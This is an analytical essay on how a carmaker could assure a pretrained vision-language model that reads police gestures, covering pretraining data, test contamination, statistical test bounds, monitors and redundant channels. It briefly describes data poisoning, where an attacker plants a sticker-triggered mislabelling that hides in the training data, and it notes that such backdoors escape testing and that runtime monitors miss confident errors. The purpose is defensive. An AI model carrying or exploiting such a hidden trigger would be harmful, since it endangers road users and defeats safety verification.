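The standard's scope statement doesn't specify when development begins, so it is unclear whether these gaps matter for conformity. If development includes pretraining, the carmaker can't satisfy clause 11 with a model whose corpus is secret. If development starts with fine-tuning, the carmaker can satisfy the clause while knowing almost nothing about the data that gave the VLM most of its abilities. The first reading has some support, since the clause also applies to unsupervised learning, which is common in pretraining. The second is more practical, and an assessor who accepted it could still ask the carmaker to justify its choice of VLM under clause 10.

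Access to the corpus alone would not solve the problem. Suppose a captioned corpus were as large as DINOv2's and one image in a million, or 142 images, had a dangerously wrong caption. Hawkins's developers check labels by random sampling, but a random sample of 10,000 images would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 142. Searching the corpus for pictures of police officers and checking those captions would be better. The carmaker could do this if it had the data, or the provider could do it for the carmaker.

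### What the model may inherit

The carmaker knows which situations its own images cover. In other situations, such as an officer on horseback, the VLM relies mostly on its pretraining, and the carmaker doesn't know whether the corpus contained 50,000 relevant pictures or none. Automated selection can leave gaps in the corpus without anyone noticing. If the seed images included few night-time views through a windscreen, the software would be unlikely to select many more.

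Wrong labels are another possible source of errors. Web images often come with text written for another purpose, so a stock-photo site might caption an officer's raised palm as a friendly greeting. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (Ramos, Ramos and Garcia, 2025) examines images that appeared in both training and test data. Models usually scored better on images they had already seen, but sometimes scored worse if the labels in the two sets differed. This is some evidence that a model can carry a label over from its training data, though it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have corrected the error.

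Someone could also plant misleading data, which is called data poisoning. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation* warns that automated pipelines are at risk because they depend on unverified external sources. An attacker might publish thousands of pictures of officers signalling stop beside a particular sticker, with captions that describe them as waving traffic through. Software that selects images by visual similarity would have no basis for rejecting them. The warning is based on how these pipelines work, so it shows that they are exposed to poisoning but not how often poisoning succeeds.

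Fine-tuning may leave inherited defects in place. In Hawkins's truck example, fine-tuning is quick because the old weights need little change. For the same reason, it may not remove an association that none of the new images contradict. Suppose the VLM learned from web pictures that people in yellow vests are construction workers. If every officer in the fine-tuning images has "POLICE" printed clearly across the vest, the model can learn to rely on the lettering and keep the old association. It might then return "no instruction" for an officer standing side-on with the lettering out of view.

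The National Academies call this kind of reliance on a non-causal correlation a shortcut. Engineers who anticipate a shortcut can design the training data to disrupt it, in this case by adding examples of officers whose lettering is hidden. They could search a corpus they had collected themselves for other suspicious patterns, but they have to guess which ones are in the VLM's training data.

### Test images the model has already seen

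The carmaker needs test images that were not in the VLM's training data. ISO/PAS 8800 includes this under independence, one of the nine dataset properties. Abbaspour and colleagues say two common violations are splitting successive frames of one video between the training and test sets, and collecting all the data on the same streets. They describe an earlier study of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets overlapped in location. Performance fell significantly when the researchers separated the sets geographically.

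Those violations occur within a dataset that the developers control, but with a pretrained model, the test images may also be in the provider's corpus. To measure this overlap, Ramos and colleagues examined 20 parts of seven well-known image datasets, including LAION, a set of about 400 million captioned web images. They compared images with a neural network and counted two as identical if their similarity score was at least 0.98, and as nearly identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. Every test benchmark they examined had some overlap with the pretraining datasets. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set and near-identical ones up to 7%, with a maximum of about 10% overall.

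The true figures could be higher. At the looser threshold, Ramos and colleagues' method recognised only 16% of the images they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered to test it. They also cite OpenAI's check of the training data for its CLIP model, which found an overlap of up to 21.5%.

Even a small overlap between the test set and the pretraining data can change the result of a safety test if it is concentrated in the difficult cases. Suppose the carmaker has 5,000 recorded encounters in which an officer signals stop, including 100 with an illuminated baton at night. The VLM handles all the others correctly but wrongly returns "proceed" in one in ten baton encounters that were not in its pretraining data. With no overlap, it should make about 10 errors, a rate of 0.2%, twice the limit of 1 in 1,000. But if 60 of the baton encounters are dashcam clips that were also in the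 pretraining data, and the VLM has memorized the right answers, the expected number of errors falls to four. The measured rate is then 0.08% and the VLM passes, although only 1.2% of the test set leaked. This concentration is plausible because people are more likely to post unusual scenes online than ordinary ones.

Public driving data can contaminate tests because a provider can download them along with other web data. If a provider used a driving dataset as a seed for automated selection, the software could also add images that closely resemble the dataset's test images. Researchers still build new tests from public images. For example, *Where Does the Answer Come From?* (2026) uses nuScenes to test how well multimodal models identify which camera view supports an answer.

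Some providers take precautions against leakage. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which describes a driving model trained partly on public datasets, reports using only the training portions of those datasets. This protects the official test portions, but not a test set that a carmaker built from the training portions, perhaps because they were larger and came with labels. The dataset's documentation may not help much either, since Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence of independence in the publications describing nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset.

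Hawkins's case has people outside the development team create the verification data, which stops developers from tuning the model to the final test. This doesn't solve the problem, because those people could unknowingly choose images that a provider had trained on years earlier. Hawkins doesn't name the source of his 52,000 images, but the dataset's size, country and number of classes match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has been public since 2011. A detector that started from a truck's perception network may never have seen those images, but a VLM trained on web data might have.

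A provider can check for overlap directly. *FineVision* (2025), which presents an open collection of training data for VLMs, compared the collection's images with those in 66 public test sets and flagged the close matches. It studied the effect of removing the flagged images but kept them in the released collection, because similarity alone does not prove contamination. A carmaker should therefore ask whether a provider has looked for overlap and what it did about any it found.

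Measurements of pretraining contamination can be uncertain. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, 2026) compares medical test images with a public collection of medical images. In one benchmark, 19.8% of the images had an extremely close match according to one image-comparison network, but only 4.2% according to another. Xu treats such matches as a sign that two datasets share sources, not as proof that they contain the same images.

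Contamination is harder to detect without access to the training data. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) tested detection methods on deliberately contaminated open models. Earlier methods failed or gave inconsistent results. The new method, which checks how well a model performs when the meaning of a test item changes, consistently identified the contaminated models. The carmaker could try something similar by editing a recorded scene so that the officer signals the opposite. A VLM that had memorised the scene might still give the original answer.

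The simplest remedy is to record new test data. In OpenAI's check of CLIP, the only datasets without substantial overlap were synthetic or created after OpenAI collected its training data. The carmaker could therefore stage encounters with officers after the provider has released the weights, and keep the recordings private. It should avoid uploading them to a hosted model whose provider might use them for training. This costs more than downloading a public dataset, but it gives the carmaker an independent test set without the provider's help.

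### What product testing can replace

The strongest reply to these concerns is that the carmaker can test how the sign reader behaves, whatever data the provider used. Even with a complete list of the training images, nobody could reliably predict how a network with billions of weights will respond to a new image. The National Academies conclude that existing verification methods can't be scaled up to provide meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models, and suggest that these models need a "trust but verify" approach.

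Data the carmaker cannot inspect may even make the car safer. A web corpus almost certainly contains images of officers on horseback, which the carmaker's own data may lack. But it is uncertain how well training on huge collections of unrelated images reduces the risk from unfamiliar objects. The National Academies list this as an open research question.

Testing can largely replace inspection of the training data for claims about performance in stated conditions. If the carmaker shows on new recordings that the vision-language model (VLM) reads batons reliably in heavy rain, it doesn't need to know how many batons were in the pretraining data. Wrong captions and unbalanced classes matter only if they affect what the model does. The carmaker would still need enough tests to support a low failure rate, which is a statistical problem for any model.

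Test results depend on the claim that the test data are independent, so testing can't replace that claim. The carmaker has to support it with evidence about the data, such as the dates of its recordings and the release date of the weights.

Testing also cannot easily rule out a defect that the tests never trigger, such as a planted response to a particular sticker. Yet according to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires verification to provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Inspecting the training data might reveal the pictures used to plant that response, but could also miss them.

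Knowing what is in the training data also helps engineers interpret a failure and decide what to test next. If a detector that the carmaker trained from scratch failed on a white baton, engineers might find that every baton in the training set was red, and they would then know to test other colours. With the VLM, they could not check the training data, so they would have less reason to believe that colour caused the failure.

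### AMLAS and reused models

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, turns evidence like this into an explicit safety argument. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Their example uses the same road-sign detector, four data criteria and three datasets as BSI's worked case. Neither source independently supports the other, because Hawkins helped write both and AMLAS contributed to the development of ISO/PAS 8800.

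AMLAS differs mainly in how much of the argument it spells out. Its argument template for data begins with the claim that the data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient. This is supported by the claims that the data requirements are good enough to make a safe model possible and that the data meet those requirements. Developers support the second of these with separate results for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. The carmaker could fill in the whole template for the images it used to fine-tune the sign reader.

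Under Paterson and colleagues' approach, developers who reuse a dataset have to argue that it suits the new purpose, while those who reuse a trained network, as in the truck example, record the choice and their reasons in a development log. But the network's weights also depend on the data used to train it, and the template for data does not include that earlier dataset. The omission matters less when the network came from another driving system, whose makers may still have its data. A carmaker could use the same short log entry for a web-trained VLM and leave nearly all of the model's training out of the data argument.

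AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, and Paterson and colleagues say their main concern is traditional machine learning rather than generative models such as large language models. It may still be adaptable, since other researchers have applied it to a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on assurance during development. The criticism is only partly fair, since the deployment stage includes monitoring in service, but the focus on development is a difficulty for pretrained models, because evidence from development is the evidence most likely to be missing.

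A carmaker could adapt AMLAS by treating the pretraining corpus as a reused dataset. It would then have to argue that the corpus was suitable for training a model to read officers' signals, but would have little evidence for this. Goal Structuring Notation, the diagram format that AMLAS uses for safety arguments, has a symbol for claims that still need support. The carmaker could put that symbol on the claim about the corpus and show separately which tests and other parts of the car limit the risk. An assessor could then see from the argument that evidence is missing and judge whether those measures make up for it.

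## Testing a model supplied by someone else

A carmaker that can't support its claims about pretraining data has to rely more on tests of the finished model. ISO/PAS 8800 covers these tests in clause 12. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, verification under the standard means confirming with objective evidence that the AI system meets its specified requirements. Validation checks that the system still achieves the safety requirements allocated to it once it is in the vehicle.

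### From component tests to the whole car

Hawkins lists the clause's requirements. Developers must test each AI component that can run by itself, then the integrated AI system. Every component test needs a pass/fail criterion, and the tests must adequately cover the safety requirements across the specified input space. To choose test cases, developers combine methods from ISO 26262 Part 6. For the sign reader, they could:

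- analyse the requirement and test each condition in it, such as rain or glare
- divide scenes into equivalence classes, such as officers with batons and officers without, and test examples from each
- test boundary values, such as an officer exactly 40 metres away
- guess likely errors from experience, such as mistaking someone hailing a taxi for an officer.

Equivalence classes are less dependable for a VLM than for ordinary software. One test can represent a whole class if the code treats every member alike, but a neural network isn't guaranteed to do that. For example, it might recognize 99 raised palms correctly and misread the next because of a shadow.

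A pass/fail criterion also requires someone to know the right answer. ISO/IEC's guidance on testing AI-based systems (2020) calls this the test oracle problem and treats it as the main challenge. Two police instructors might disagree about what an officer's half-raised arm means. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that testers often turn to metamorphic testing, which checks how outputs relate to each other. For example, slightly darkening an image shouldn't change the VLM's answer, whatever the right answer is. This produces more test cases, but a consistently wrong model would pass.

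Hawkins's developers include extreme conditions and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They also gradually increase artificial haze to find where the detector drops below its required score. The detector meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5. Vehicle engineers can use such a result to restrict the ODD to lighter fog.

Integration tests then join the components step by step. The sign reader's cropping program might cut off an officer's hand, and then even a perfect VLM would give the wrong message. A general-purpose model can also behave differently once it is connected to a vehicle. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) describes an experiment in which language models drove a Toyota Corolla around cones. The format of the tool output and the framing of the task together determined whether the models would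 drive or refuse. A VLM that refused to answer in the car would return none of the sign reader's four messages, even if it had passed every component test.

Validation takes place with the AI system in the vehicle, and some of the evidence can come from simulation. The trade publication All About Industries describes simulation as essential to assurance under ISO/PAS 8800, because nobody can drive through every kind of snowstorm or tunnel glare. The standard's own comparison of virtual and physical testing is about a page at most. For a VLM trained largely on photographs, the carmaker would first need to show that the model makes similar errors with simulated officers and real ones. It could film actors on a closed track, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and compare the model's answers.

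### Which tests need access to the model's inside

Most of these tests need only the model's inputs and outputs, but some measures in Annex G need more. ISO's 2024 draft lists attention and saliency maps, which show which parts of an image most influenced an answer. It also lists confidence calibration, which checks whether answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The table adds two methods from the research literature.

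| Test or analysis | What the integrator needs | Possible with a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Component tests, including altered images | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Integration tests and vehicle validation | Inputs, outputs and a fixed version | Only if the provider keeps the version unchanged |
| Confidence calibration | A probability for each answer | Only if the provider returns one |
| Attention or saliency maps | Internal values of the network | No, unless the provider runs the analysis |
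| Neuron coverage | The activity of individual neurons | No, unless the provider runs the analysis |
| Formal verification | The weights and architecture | No, unless the provider runs the analysis |

The carmaker downloaded the weights, so it could attempt everything in the table. A saliency map might show that the VLM responds to the word "POLICE" on a vest and not to the officer's arm. Neuron coverage, which measures how many of the network's neurons the tests have activated, is less informative because activating every neuron doesn't give a failure rate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* accepts that such measures can point to systematic errors, but objects that they don't account for the statistical nature of AI. Formal verification aims to prove that no input within a defined range changes the answer. Hawkins's developers use it for a small detector, but the National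 Academies conclude that existing methods don't scale to foundation models.

Testers without the weights can use black-box coverage criteria, which measure how thoroughly the tests explore the possible inputs or outputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) finds that these criteria remain largely limited to computer vision and classification. That is a bigger problem for a VLM that answers in free text than for the sign reader, whose task is close to classification because it has only four permitted messages.

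Black-box tests can also reveal whether a model uses the image. Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026), in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, asked six small open-weight VLMs yes-or-no questions about driving scenes, then replaced the images with blanks. The models still gave confident driving decisions. With the images, the best model was right on 78.3% of questions about bad weather. Another, SmolVLM, scored 66.7% overall, but was right on 85.8% of the questions whose answer was "no" and only 43.8% of those whose answer was "yes". The carmaker could run the same checks on its sign reader. If the model answered "proceed" to a blank image, the carmaker would know that the answer wasn't based on seeing an officer.

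### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that the VLM has a probability *p* of failing on a randomly chosen trial. The probability that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so

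*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand images without an error therefore support a failure rate no higher than about 0.3%. If the car processes one image a second, that rate would produce

3,600 × 0.003 ≈ 11 errors an hour.

The model may make far fewer errors, but the test can't show that. Werling and colleagues use a Bayesian method that estimates the failure probability at 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 trials without a failure. This is compatible with 3/*n* because it is an average over the plausible values, while 3/*n* is an upper limit.

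The sign reader may return a false "proceed" in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters. To support this limit at 95% confidence, the carmaker needs about 3,000 encounters without one, and more if any failures occur:

| False "proceed" answers in the test | Encounters needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

In the earlier example of a UL 4600 test, the VLM gave three false "proceed" answers in 5,000 encounters. The measured rate of 0.06% is within the limit, but the upper bound of 0.16% exceeds it, so the test doesn't show with 95% confidence that the VLM meets the requirement.

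These encounters are rare in ordinary driving. If an officer stops the car once every 100 hours, 3,000 encounters take 300,000 hours. Ten test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need more than eight years. Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove a vehicle safe through test driving alone. Having the weights doesn't reduce the driving needed unless the carmaker can use them to support some other argument about failures.

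The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the trials are independent and that the encounters are a random sample of what the car will meet. Successive video frames are not independent, so a thousand frames from ten encounters are closer to ten trials than to a thousand. The exact bound for ten trials without a failure is 26%. Staged scenes are quicker to collect than a random sample, but the carmaker chooses their mix, so their failure rate may be higher or lower than the rate on the road.

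The labels must be correct, the weights and the question must stay the same, and the test images must not have appeared in the training data. The carmaker can also count each test set only once. If the VLM fails and engineers fine-tune it and repeat the test on the same images, a second result without errors does not count as a thousand new trials.

### The Gothenburg study

*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas et al., September 2026) proposes a test that developers could use to qualify VLMs before putting them in vehicles. The researchers used 1,000 front-camera images from nuScenes, all recorded in Boston during the day. They tested two of OpenAI's hosted models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5-preview, and LLaVA, an open model that they ran locally.

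The prompt was to list cars, buses, trucks, bicycles, motorcycles, pedestrians and traffic lights, with the colour of each light. The models had to follow eight rules, which included ignoring anyone on the pavement, listing an object once for each time it appeared and returning nothing if they detected no relevant objects. Two people each labelled half the images under the same rules, then checked each other's work and agreed completely. Software compared the labels with the models' answers, allowing for synonyms.

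The researchers counted any difference between the model's list of objects and the labels as a hallucination, including an overlooked object or a wrong count. They also calculated a normalised rate by dividing the number of differences by the number of objects in the two lists combined, counting matching objects once. For example, if an image shows two cars and a red light, and the model lists one car, a red light and a bus, it has overlooked a car and invented a bus. That makes two differences among four objects, a rate of 50%.

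| Result | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a perfect answer | 7.8% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Images with at least one difference | 92.2% | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Average normalised rate | 73.3% | 50.8% | 41.0% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Overlooked objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |

All three models missed more objects than they invented, and GPT-4o missed almost 14 for every one it invented. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues consider missed objects the more serious error because the car may hit them. GPT-4.5-preview had the best results overall but invented more objects than GPT-4o, so a carmaker worried about the sudden braking this can cause might not choose it. A statistical test showed that the differences between the models were very unlikely to be due to chance.

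Requiring a perfect answer is a strict standard that is only loosely related to danger. Missing one of ten cars in a distant queue counts as a failure, just like missing the only pedestrian in the road. The 71.3% therefore doesn't measure how often a car using GPT-4.5-preview would do something unsafe. The test may also have been too easy in other respects, since it had no night scenes or bad weather. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and that unknown training data may have affected the results, which matters because nuScenes is public and the model may have been trained on it.

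### The self-checking monitor

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues also tested a monitor that doesn't need a correct answer to compare against, so it could work on the road. LLaVA described each image five times, and GPT-4o judged whether each of the other four descriptions supported the first. If the average score was above 0.5, the monitor accepted the first description. The idea is that hallucinated details will tend to vary between descriptions more than details that are really in the image.

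The monitor had a precision of 92%, a recall of 8% and a balanced accuracy of 53%. These figures are easy to misread, because the researchers treated a correct description as the positive class. A recall of 8% does not mean that the monitor caught 8% of hallucinations. It means that the monitor accepted only 8% of the correct descriptions. In the first of two nearly identical runs, the 1,000 descriptions divided as follows:

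| | Monitor accepted | Monitor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct description | 57 | 633 |
| Incorrect description | 5 | 305 |

The monitor accepted 62 descriptions, of which 57 were correct, giving a precision of 92%. It rejected 305 of the 310 incorrect descriptions (98%), but only because it rejected almost everything, and it accepted just 8% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the 8% and the 98%, or 53%. A monitor that decided at random would score 50%.

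The table also conflicts with the main results. It lists 690 of LLaVA's 1,000 descriptions as correct, but LLaVA gave perfect answers for only 78 of the same images (7.8%). Generating new descriptions would change the count only a little. Swapped class labels wouldn't explain the gap either, because 310 descriptions would still be correct. The researchers must have either used a looser criterion for the monitor, which the paper doesn't explain, or made an error.

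The discrepancy affects how impressive the 92% precision is. Accepting every description would already give a precision of 69% if 69% of them were correct to begin with, but only 7.8% if 7.8% were correct, in which case 92% would be a much larger improvement.

Slow responses are another obstacle. In a sample of ten prompts per model, responses took six seconds on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. The researchers say the arrangement is not yet ideal for time-critical control, though smaller local models on better hardware might make it faster.

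### How newer models perform

The models in the study are old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-4.5-preview in February 2025. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026) compares GPT-4o with several newer models. GPT-4o scored 74.3 overall, Gemini 3 Pro 78.3 and GPT-5.5 80.1. GPT-5.5 scored much higher than GPT-4o on understanding motion (68.9 against 54.1) but lower on combining camera views (76.7 against 89.4). A carmaker therefore can't assume that a newer model is better than the old one at every task.

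The strongest current models rarely fail simple visual questions on a single attempt, but are less reliable when they must be right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

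Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. These results are discouraging for the sign reader, which has little time to reason anyway. However, they overstate how often models fail on ordinary images, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

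Models are still particularly weak at counting, which a perfect answer in the Gothenburg test requires. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% overall and 27.5% of the counting questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably, so these are not everyday success rates either. But they counted a question as solved if any one of three attempts was right, which is too lenient a standard for a car.

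Open-weight models that a carmaker can download have the same weakness on road scenes. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 of them. The best scores were 73.8 out of 100 for judging whether an object was present and about 39 for counting. Two models specialised for driving scored only 66.8 and 50.2 on presence, so extra training on driving data doesn't guarantee better basic perception.

None of these benchmarks repeats the Gothenburg task. A current model would probably give more perfect answers than GPT-4.5-preview did, but the published scores can't show how many more.

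### Whether this counts as qualification

Qualification means something narrower in ISO 26262 than in the study's title. The Gothenburg prompt could serve as a small part of the specification that the standard requires, and the comparison with human labels gives repeatable results against it. But the study has no pass mark and no vehicle hazard from which to derive one. It also provides no evidence about how the models' developers worked.

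Even if the test had a pass mark, its results would be hard to use in a qualification. Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 expects engineers to resolve every error they identify, which is unrealistic for perception. GPT-4.5-preview overlooked 1,591 objects in this test. ISO/PAS 8800 suits such a component better because it lets developers report remaining weaknesses to the vehicle's engineers.

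The study is more useful as a screening test, and it is also presented as a way to compare models and choose between them. Rejecting a model takes much less evidence than accepting one. If the sign reader gave ten false "proceed" answers in 1,000 encounters, the carmaker could safely discard it, because a model that just met the 1-in-1,000 limit would do that badly only about once in nine million such tests. If it gave no false answers, the carmaker would still need another 2,000 encounters before accepting it.

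A carmaker could build on the Gothenburg method by counting only objects that matter to the car's path, setting a limit for each kind of error and recording new images across its whole ODD, including at night. It would also have to test the exact weights that go into the car. Those results could support component verification under clause 12 of ISO/PAS 8800, but not qualification under ISO 26262, which also depends on how the provider developed the model.

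## Monitors, redundancy and updates in service

If a carmaker can't test its VLM thoroughly enough to trust every answer, it can design the rest of the car to depend less on the VLM. ISO/PAS 8800 allows this. According to Hawkins, one objective of its clause 10 is to identify architectural measures against weaknesses found after deployment. Annex G of ISO's 2024 draft has entries on redundancy, unfamiliar data and monitoring of the environment.

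### A simpler checker

A well-known arrangement pairs a complex component with a simple one that can block its output. In their battery example, Skoglund and colleagues use a conventional monitor that measures voltage and temperature, and blocks the neural network's charge estimate if acting on it could make the battery overheat uncontrollably. Engineers can then assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor, which is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level.

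The network can go without safety requirements only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure the network might have. Skoglund and colleagues assigned each sensor failure listed in ISO 26262 to either the monitor or the network. They assigned several to the network, including an estimate that sticks at a plausible value, and engineers need evidence under ISO/PAS 8800 for those failures.

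The same exercise for the sign reader leaves the VLM with most of the difficult work.

| Failure of the VLM | What a simple checker can do | What remains with the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing answer | Slow the car after a time limit | Answering often enough to avoid needless delays |
| Answer outside the four messages | Reject it | Answering often enough to avoid needless delays |
| Answer that changes between frames | Wait until several frames agree | Errors that persist |
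| "Proceed" while traffic is crossing | Veto it, using radar or lidar | "Proceed" when the other vehicle is still out of view |
| "Proceed" when a raised baton means stop | Nothing, if the junction looks clear | The whole requirement |

Suppose that the checker catches six out of ten false "proceed" answers. The VLM may then give one in 400 encounters, and the sign reader as a whole still meets its limit:

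1/400 × 0.4 = 1/1,000.

Supporting the new limit of 1 error in 400 encounters takes about 1,200 encounters without an error, compared with 3,000 for the original limit. But the carmaker also has to show that the checker catches six out of ten errors. A VLM that just met the new limit would make only about three errors in 1,200 encounters, too few to measure the checker's catch rate. Engineers could test the checker on artificial errors, although these may be easier to catch than real ones.

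### What a checker cannot detect

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a checker on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. They required the detector to recognise a pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult scenes with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the checker caught 29 of those failures. In one scene, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The checker raised an alarm because a nearby pedestrian had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area.

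Yang and Wang defined failure by the same rule that the checker enforces, so the detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The two failures the checker missed are more relevant to the sign reader. In both, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that forbids labelling a pedestrian this way. A simulator can apply that rule because it records what every object is. On the road, the checker would first have to recognise the pedestrian, which is the task the detector got wrong.

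Gestures are even harder to check because no sensor measures what a police officer wants, whereas the battery monitor can rely on a thermometer. To detect that the VLM has misread a raised baton as "proceed", a checker would have to interpret the gesture itself. If a simple program could do that reliably, the VLM would be unnecessary. The carmaker could use a second AI model as the checker, but that model would also need evidence under ISO/PAS 8800. The self-checking monitor from the Gothenburg study is not very encouraging either, because it rejected almost everything.

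### Unfamiliar images and low confidence

A checker can also examine the input. In Hawkins's example, the program that prepares the images might reject any that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of a damaged camera. A rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state, in which it poses no unreasonable risk. A sharp image of an unusual scene would still pass these checks. Out-of-distribution detection aims to find such images by measuring how much they differ from the training data.

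With a pretrained model, the carmaker can usually measure only how much an image differs from its own fine-tuning images. An officer on horseback might look unfamiliar by that measure even though the VLM had learned about mounted police from the web, and the car would then stop unnecessarily. Even so, an unfamiliar image is a reason for caution. The VLM could also misread a baton at dusk that looks quite ordinary by the same measure, so a familiar image is weak evidence that the answer is right.

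Low model confidence can also serve as a warning. In the hands-off driving example from Abbaspour and colleagues, software calculates the probability that the car is on a permitted road, updating it at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds, which alerts the driver and slows the car. The sign reader could use a similar threshold, but a Level 4 car has no driver to alert. A threshold also can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence, such as the one with the statue.

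### When stopping is not safe

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how robotaxis can create risks by stopping, which is often the safe state for an automated car. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Nobody definitively linked these incidents to an injury, but blocking a fire engine puts people elsewhere at risk. In another case, an overloaded mobile network near a concert left a group of robotaxis stranded.

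The sign reader could cause the same problem. An officer might wave the car forward to clear a path for an ambulance, and the VLM might read the gesture correctly. If the checker, itself a safety measure, vetoed the VLM's answer, the car would block the ambulance.

Restarting can also take time. An automated vehicle that can't continue its trip brings itself to a minimal risk condition, usually a stop in a reasonably safe place. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), ISO 23793-1 requires human interaction with the system before driving resumes. Yang and Wang had no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenes, but they calculate that the true rate could be as high as 3.6%. If officers waved a fleet's cars through 100 times a day, a checker with that false-alarm rate would cause about four needless stops daily, each of which might need a person to resolve it. The carmaker could reduce these stops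 by having the car pause briefly and query the VLM again before ending the trip.

### Two channels that fail together

The carmaker could instead add a second channel, for example another network that reads the officer's signals. Suppose that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a common cause, such as a kind of baton that neither network has learned to recognise. These shared failures alone occur once in 10,000 demands:

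0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.

The remaining, independent failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they add little to the total. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as the first calculation suggests.

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail about once in |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 demands |
| 1% | 91,000 demands |
| 10% | 9,900 demands |
| 60% | 1,700 demands |

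The last row has some experimental basis. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) trained image classifiers with different data, architectures and starting weights. Even among the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was about 0.60, where 1 would mean that they always failed together. For two channels with the same small failure rate, the correlation is almost equal to the share of one channel's failures that also occur in the other. The experiments used small academic image sets, so the figure may not apply to rare failures on the road.

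The assumption of independence matters so much because it reduces the testing needed. Under the formula that Gottschalk and colleagues derive, a carmaker could support a claim of a one-in-a-million joint failure rate by testing each channel on about 3,700 demands. Without the assumption, it would have to test the pair on about three million. The fleet of 1,000 cars in the earlier examples meets about 100 stop signals a day, so testing would take 37 days with the assumption and 82 years without it.

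Evidence of independence also takes a long time to collect. To show with 95% confidence that no more than a tenth of one channel's failures also affect the other, the carmaker needs about 30 failures of the first channel, none of which affected the second. At one failure in 1,000 encounters, the same fleet would take 300 days to collect them.

### Models with a common ancestor

Two networks fine-tuned from one base model have more in common than the networks in that experiment. They share most of their training data and start from the same weights, so anything the base model learned wrongly may survive in both.

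*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, on another set of questions, between models with the same architecture. When Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and the related Llama 3.1 text model were both wrong, they chose the same option 97% of the time.

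These percentages suggest how often comparing the channels would reveal a joint failure. They don't give the share of failures in common, because Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The sign reader also has three wrong messages for each right one. If one channel wrongly returns "proceed" and the other wrongly returns "no instruction", the car can respond to the disagreement by waiting. This would catch 40% of joint failures if the channels gave the same wrong message in 60% of them, but only 3% if they did so in 97%. The questions tested general knowledge in text, so the rates for gestures could be quite different.

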